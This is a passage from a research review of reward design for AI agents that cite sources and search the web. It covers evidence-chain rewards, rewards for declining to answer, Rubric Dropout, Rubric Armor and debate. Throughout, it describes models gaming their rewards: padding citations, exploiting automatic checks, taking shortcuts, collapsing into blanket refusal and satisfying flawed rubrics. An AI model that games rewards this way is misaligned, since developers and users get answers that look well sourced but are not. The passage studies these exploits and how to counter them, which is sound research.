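| ASQA, citation recall | 74.8% | 74.9% | 77.8% |
| ASQA, citation precision | 68.0% | 69.4% | 76.3% |

Separate scores probably work better because the model can learn which sentence or citation earned or lost points. On a third dataset, where the answers are lists, citation recall and precision rose by only about one point each. The researchers also measured citations with much the same automatic checks they had used as rewards, so some of the improvement could come from the model exploiting those checks.

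Huang and colleagues then removed parts of the reward, testing this only with the method that trains on the best-scoring answers. With the correctness reward alone, the model wrote longer answers that included slightly more key facts, but citation recall on ASQA was 49.5%, compared with 77.7% under the full reward. With the citation rewards alone, recall was 79.4% and the model included slightly fewer key facts. Because only the reward changed, the comparison shows that optimising for correct content alone can leave citations much worse than optimising for content and citations together.

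Rewarding the model for supported sentences improved its citations but hardly changed its measured accuracy on ExpertQA, a set of specialist questions that the researchers kept out of training. The share of sentences supported by their citations rose from 51.3% to 66.1%, while a separate automatic measure of factual accuracy went from 83.5% to 83.8%.

The researchers also read 30 of the trained model's answers. Their percentages correspond to 19 citation errors: 12 misread passages, six irrelevant citations and one mix-up between two passages. Some of the irrelevant citations appeared when no passage answered the question. The model then answered from memory and cited a passage anyway, although the reward penalised this.

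### Rewarding a complete chain of evidence

*Chaining the Evidence* extends this approach to agents that search the web. Software generates its training questions by following links between facts and hiding the names along the way, so each question contains the facts that an agent should verify. An invented example is "Which town is the birthplace of the novelist who won a national prize in 1987 and studied at a university founded by a bishop?"

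Before training, a language model splits each question into separate facts and marks the names that the agent has to find. Here they are the university $U$, the novelist $N$ and the town $T$:

1. A bishop founded $U$.
2. $N$ studied at $U$.
3. $N$ won the prize in 1987.
4. $N$ was born in $T$.

The reward, called Citation-aware Rubric Rewards, counts a fact only if it passes three checks:

- **Names:** The final response must name everything hidden in the fact. A response that never names the university gets no credit for facts 1 and 2.
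- **Support:** A judge fills in the names and decides whether the cited pages fully support the fact. It uses only text that the agent retrieved during its search, so an invented web address adds nothing.
- **Connection:** The fact must link to the agent's final answer through other supported facts.

Suppose the agent supports facts 1, 3 and 4 but finds nothing for fact 2, where the novelist studied. Facts 3 and 4 both lead to the town. Fact 1 doesn't, because the university is connected to the novelist only through fact 2. The evidence score is therefore 2/4, or 0.5.

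Without the connection check, an agent could earn credit by naming any university that a bishop founded. The paper reports that when the researchers removed the check, agents learned to find names that fitted isolated facts but were unrelated to the answer. For the smaller of the study's two models, accuracy on BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts, was 15.1% without the check and 17.5% with it.

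The evidence score $E$ then becomes a bonus for correct answers:

$$R = (1-\alpha)\,C + \alpha\, C\,\frac{E}{E_{\max}}, \qquad \alpha = 0.3$$

Here $C$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $E_{\max}$ is the best evidence score among the agent's attempts at the same question. A correct answer gets 1 point with the best evidence, 0.85 with half as much, and 0.7 with no supported facts. A wrong answer gets 0, however well the agent sourced it.

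The restriction to correct answers matters because the training method compares attempts at the same question and reinforces those that score above average. Most attempts fail early in training, so if evidence earned points on its own, a wrong answer with good citations would often score highest in its group, and training would make similar answers more common. When the researchers rewarded evidence in wrong answers too, accuracy fell from 17.5% to 13.3% on BrowseComp and from 24.7% to 14.0% on a Chinese version of the test. A larger bonus for correct answers, with $\alpha$ at 0.5, also lowered accuracy on GAIA, a test of general assistants, from 50.2% to 42.4%.

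The main comparison is with training that rewards only the final answer. Both kinds of training started from Qwen3 models that had learned to imitate a stronger model's successful searches. The table shows accuracy for the 30-billion-parameter version, which had twice as much room for its searches in testing as in training.

| Test | After imitation | Reward for answer only | Reward for answer and evidence |
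|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 20.5% | 18.9% | 24.8% |
| BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese) | 24.7% | 26.1% | 33.3% |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 54.3% | 52.0% | 57.7% |
| GAIA | 50.8% | 51.1% | 56.3% |

The evidence reward was better by 6 points on average, and by 8 points for the 4-billion-parameter model. At the length used in training, the advantages were smaller, at 2.6 and 5.1 points. These scores are useful independent evidence because they depend on the final answer, not on the citations. Sourcing and accuracy improved together here, unlike on ExpertQA.

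The answer-only reward also seems to have encouraged shortcuts. As training went on, agents with this reward searched less, and in the paper's examples they settled on an answer after checking only the last few facts in the question. The researchers compared the larger models on BrowseComp questions that all of them had answered correctly. Of the 10.1 facts in the average question, the imitation model had connected evidence for 4.5, the answer-only model for 4.0 and the evidence-trained model for 5.2.

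The fall from 4.5 to 4.0 is small, but it shows browsing agents' sourcing getting worse under a reward that ignores sourcing. The rise to 5.2 is less surprising because the evidence reward directly encourages sourcing. Even when the evidence-trained agent got the answer right, it lacked connected evidence for about half of the facts, and its cited pages did not fully support about a third of them. The bonus may be partly responsible, since it depends on the best attempt in the group. A correct attempt with connected evidence for only two facts out of ten still receives the full bonus if no other attempt, right or wrong, has more.

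The reward doesn't directly penalise citation padding either. The judge reads all the cited pages together, so an extra page can add support but never lowers the score. The only safeguard is a limit of 20 cited addresses. On the questions above, the evidence-trained agent cited 4.3 pages on average, compared with 3.8 after imitation, so it had not learned to cite as many pages as the limit allowed.

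In a small check of 164 decisions from ten searches, the judge's decisions about whether the cited pages supported a fact matched a human reviewer's 95.1% of the time.

The approach depends on questions that state everything the agent must verify. Open questions, such as whether a supplement works, don't do this, and *Chaining the Evidence* acknowledges that the method may not transfer directly to training on them. A judge on DeepResearch Bench did rate the trained agents' reports higher, giving the larger model 42.0 with the evidence reward and 39.3 with the answer-only reward. But the judge scored comprehensiveness, insight, readability and instruction-following, so its scores are a poor measure of how fairly the reports represented the evidence.

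### Rewarding an agent for declining to answer

An agent whose search fails can't produce good evidence, and a reward that gives nothing for "not enough information" encourages it to guess. *To Answer or to Abstain*, from July 2026, combines a reward for declining to answer with a penalty for irrelevant citations to counter "citation hacking".

The training signal adds a judge's score for coverage of the necessary evidence to the outcome reward, and subtracts its score for redundancy, or irrelevant citations:

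$$A = 2\,z_{\text{outcome}} + 3\,z_{\text{coverage}} - z_{\text{redundancy}}$$

Each $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which an attempt is above or below the average for the same question. The weights favour coverage so heavily that if extra citations raise coverage and redundancy by one standard deviation each, the agent gains 2 points overall. Padding loses points when it adds no coverage, but an agent that is unsure which document matters may still gain by citing several. The main experiments vary the reward for declining and keep the citation terms fixed, so they don't measure how much padding the penalty prevents.

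The outcome reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and $r$ for declining. An agent that knew its probability of being right would answer whenever that probability was above $r$. Kalai and colleagues proposed a similar scoring rule that penalizes wrong answers instead of rewarding declining.

A fixed reward $r$ for declining to answer failed badly when the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without first showing it examples of good searches. With $r$ at only 0.05, the model declined 99.9% of questions, whereas it answered 49.3% correctly when there was no reward for declining.

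The paper calls the collapse reward hacking, but declining every question is a poor way to raise the score. It earns 0.05 points on average, about a tenth of what the same model could earn by answering. The model more likely collapsed because declining was easy to learn and earned a small reward every time, while successful searches were rare at first. Once the model almost never searched, training had no successes to reinforce.

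The researchers therefore set the reward separately for each question. They first measured how often an ordinary trained agent answered the question correctly, which gives a success rate $p$. The basic reward for declining is

$$r = 1 - \max(p,\,0.05)^{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is a "courage" setting between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.2$, a question that the earlier agent got right 30% of the time has a reward of about 0.21 for declining. A question that it almost never got right has a reward of about 0.45. Declining therefore pays more on hard questions. The reward also falls when the model declines more often than expected across a batch, and rises when it declines less often.

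The table shows averages over three sets of questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia. In these runs, the model had first learned from 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model.

| Reward for declining | Correct | Declined | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| Adjusted, $\gamma = 0.2$ | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |
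| Adjusted, $\gamma = 1$ | 45.8% | 38.3% | 73.8% |

With the adjusted reward at $\gamma = 0.2$, the share of all questions that the agent answered wrongly fell from about 44% to 28%, while the share it answered correctly fell by 2.3 points. That seems worthwhile for most research uses. At $\gamma = 1$, the agent made even fewer errors but lost nearly one in six of its correct answers.

Training on unanswerable questions had less predictable results. When these made up 30% of the training questions, a model given no earlier examples declined 52.2% of test questions, while a model given earlier examples declined only 1.8%.

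Even with a well-calibrated reward, an agent may refuse some kinds of questions unfairly often. *To Answer or to Abstain* warns that models tend to know less about minority cultures and less common languages, so an agent could learn to decline questions involving them more often. The reward also doesn't help when an agent finds plausible but one-sided evidence, because the agent then has no obvious reason to decline.

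### Limiting optimisation

The simplest way to limit the damage from a flawed score is to optimise against it less. WebGPT's developers did this by stopping reinforcement learning early and by using a KL penalty, which limits how far the model moves from its starting point. In experiments with simulated raters, Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had much the same effect as early stopping and didn't produce a better model at any given distance from the starting point. *To Answer or to Abstain* removed the penalty and used a different method to keep the model's outputs varied.

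A more recent experiment shows how much early stopping can help when the developer has a better evaluator. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical and scientific questions, using GPT-4o-mini to grade the answers against rubrics. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded the model's answers to questions not used in training.

As in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the training judge's score kept rising after the stronger judge's score had peaked. On the medical questions, the stronger judge's score for the largest model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. On the science questions, it peaked at 67.5% and fell to about 46% by step 600. Stopping training at the peak would have avoided that drop of more than 20 points.

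To stop training at the peak, a developer needs an evaluator that can detect it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost about 20 times as much per token as the training judge, so it is affordable for occasional checks but expensive for scoring every answer. If both evaluators give higher scores to well-cited but one-sided answers, neither score will fall and the developer will have no reason to stop.

### Changing the rubric during training

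Rubric Dropout is meant to slow the decline itself. At each training step, it ignores a random share of the rubric's criteria and scores every answer to a question on the rest. Suppose a model learns that a neat bulleted summary always satisfies the criterion "is well organised". Under ordinary training, this trick earns points at every step. If half of the criteria are removed each time, it earns them only about half the time, while an answer that is better in many respects still scores well on most selections of criteria.

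The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the model with 8 billion parameters. The late average covers steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria ignored | Medical, best score | Medical, late average | Science, best score | Science, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout hardly changed the best medical score and raised the best science score by about two points. It mainly slowed the later decline. On science questions, stopping ordinary training at its peak would still have given a better model than continuing with dropout to the end. Dropout and early stopping can be combined, and dropout seems most useful when a developer can't tell exactly when to stop.

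Dropout, which ignores half of the criteria at each training step, also reduced the share of criteria that the training judge credited but the stronger judge rejected, from 37.3% to 29.5% on science questions. That is still a lot of false credit, and dropout can't correct a judge that wrongly credits the remaining criteria.

Rubrics often contain several criteria that ask for the same thing, so a trick can keep earning points from one when dropout removes another. Yang and colleagues therefore tested a variant that removes similar criteria together. If two such criteria each have a 50% chance of removal, independent dropout removes both 25% of the time, while the variant removes both 50% of the time. In the reported comparisons, the variant raised the stronger judge's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

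Most of these results come from single training runs, and the one repeated experiment gave two different outcomes, which is a reason for caution. On medical questions, the researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter model twice with half of the criteria removed. The late average was 26.2% in the first run, 3 points above the 23.2% from ordinary training, but only 23.1% in the second. The largest gains from removing similar criteria together come from the same setting, and that comparison uses the weaker of the two runs. The 7-point gain on science questions is larger than the difference between those two runs, but the researchers ran that experiment only once.

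Rubric Dropout has not been shown to improve citations. The models in these experiments answered without searching, and they met almost none of the criteria that asked for citations. The largest model met 0.5% of them, both without dropout and with half of the criteria removed. However, its success rate on criteria that asked for limitations rose from 52.4% to 64.8%. That improvement is relevant to the problem of one-sided answers, but the smaller model did not show it.

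### Attacking the rubric before training

A rubric can also be exploitable because its author forgot to include a criterion. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France. An answer that does this but places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

This research, by a different group from the one behind Rubric Dropout, tries to find such gaps before training. A language model writes an answer that satisfies every criterion but has a serious defect. One judge checks that the answer gets full marks, and another checks that the defect is real. Another model then revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact. The process repeats for up to seven rounds, stopping early if three in a row produce no change.

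The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. Rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question picked the better answer 70.1% of the time, averaged over nine test sets. The repaired rubrics did so 77.1% of the time, and those from the best rival method 74.0%. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible defects instead of writing actual bad answers.

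They then trained three small models on 2,000 ordinary chat requests with rubrics from five methods. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 28.9% before training, 30.2% after training with directly written rubrics and 33.6% after training with repaired ones.

The adjustment for length makes it less likely that the models won just by writing more. But Yang and colleagues didn't track whether the rubric score diverged from an independent score during training, and they describe their evidence on reward hacking as indirect. They also didn't train models to search or cite.

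The method could probably find some citation exploits. For example, an attacking model could attach five irrelevant sources to each sentence, and the revised rubric could then require every citation to support its sentence. Cherry-picking would be harder to catch. A judge that sees only the question and a one-sided answer can't confirm the defect if it has no information about the nine other trials the answer left out. The attacking model would have to supply those trials, or the judge would need a search tool to look for them.

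### Debate and contrary evidence

None of the rewards above gives an agent points specifically for reporting evidence against its answer. Huang and colleagues' reward gives a supported sentence the same citation points whether it reports a contradictory trial or adds another detail from a favourable one. The evidence-chain reward checks only the facts needed to reach a known answer.

WebGPT's developers suggested debate as a remedy, because it gives a second model an incentive to find what the first left out. Suppose that only one of ten trials found that a supplement works. One agent argues that the supplement works and cites that trial. Its opponent earns points for persuading the judge that the supplement doesn't work, so it looks for the other nine. The judge only has to compare the two cases, without searching for the trials. The opponent can also challenge a false premise that a single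 agent might accept.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested a related form of debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two models read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge couldn't read the story, but software marked which of the debaters' quotations matched it exactly. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the debate nor the story. For language model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

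These baselines are weak, because a judge with neither the story nor an argument can do little more than guess. But the result shows that verified quotations from both sides can help someone who hasn't read the source. In the Belphins example from Wen and colleagues' experiment, a real quotation persuaded an evaluator that the robots were aliens. An opponent could have quoted the evidence that they were robots.

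*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that debate beat a judge answering alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. The results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters. A person reading a research agent's report has usually read few of the agent's sources, so they are closer to the judge who lacked the text.

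The story experiments were much easier than web research because each question had one correct answer and both debaters had all the evidence. On the web, two agents that use the same search engine may miss the same trials. Both sides can also find real sources for most disputed claims, so the judge has to weigh the quality of those sources and may choose badly if it favours impressive names. If the evidence is overwhelmingly on one side, giving each side equal space could make a settled question look open.

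A developer could instead reward an agent directly for reporting contrary evidence, using questions for which experts have already collected the relevant studies. With a medical review that lists ten trials, for example, a judge could check whether an answer reports the overall result or only the one favourable trial. An agent could easily exploit a reward for any mention of disagreement by adding a token objection to every answer. The reward would need to depend on how closely the balance of the answer matches the balance of the collected evidence. It would also have to apply to questions where the evidence agrees, so that the agent doesn't learn to invent controversy.

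### Which exploits each remedy addresses

The table compares the remedies on the exploits they target. "Tested on cited answers" means that researchers trained or evaluated models that cited sources, even if the models didn't search for them.

| Remedy | Exploits it addresses | Tested on cited answers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rewards for citation recall and precision | Citation padding; sources that say less than the claim | Yes, with passages supplied | Cherry-picking; false sources |
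| Evidence-chain reward | Fabricated citations; unsupported steps; answers found by shortcuts | Yes, with web search | Padding up to 20 pages; cherry-picking |
| Coverage reward with a redundancy penalty | Citing every retrieved document | Yes, with Wikipedia search | Extra citations that add some coverage |
| Reward for declining | Guesses after a failed search | Yes, with Wikipedia search | Confident answers from one-sided evidence |
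| KL penalty and early stopping | Exploits that grow with optimisation | Yes, in WebGPT, but not as a separate comparison | Habits present before optimisation; biases that all evaluators share |
| Rubric Dropout | Templates that satisfy the same criterion every time | No | Criteria that the judge credits wrongly |
| RubricArmor | Missing or vague criteria | No | Defects that its judge can't recognise |
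| Debate | Cherry-picking; false premises | Yes, with verified quotations from a story | Evidence that neither side finds |
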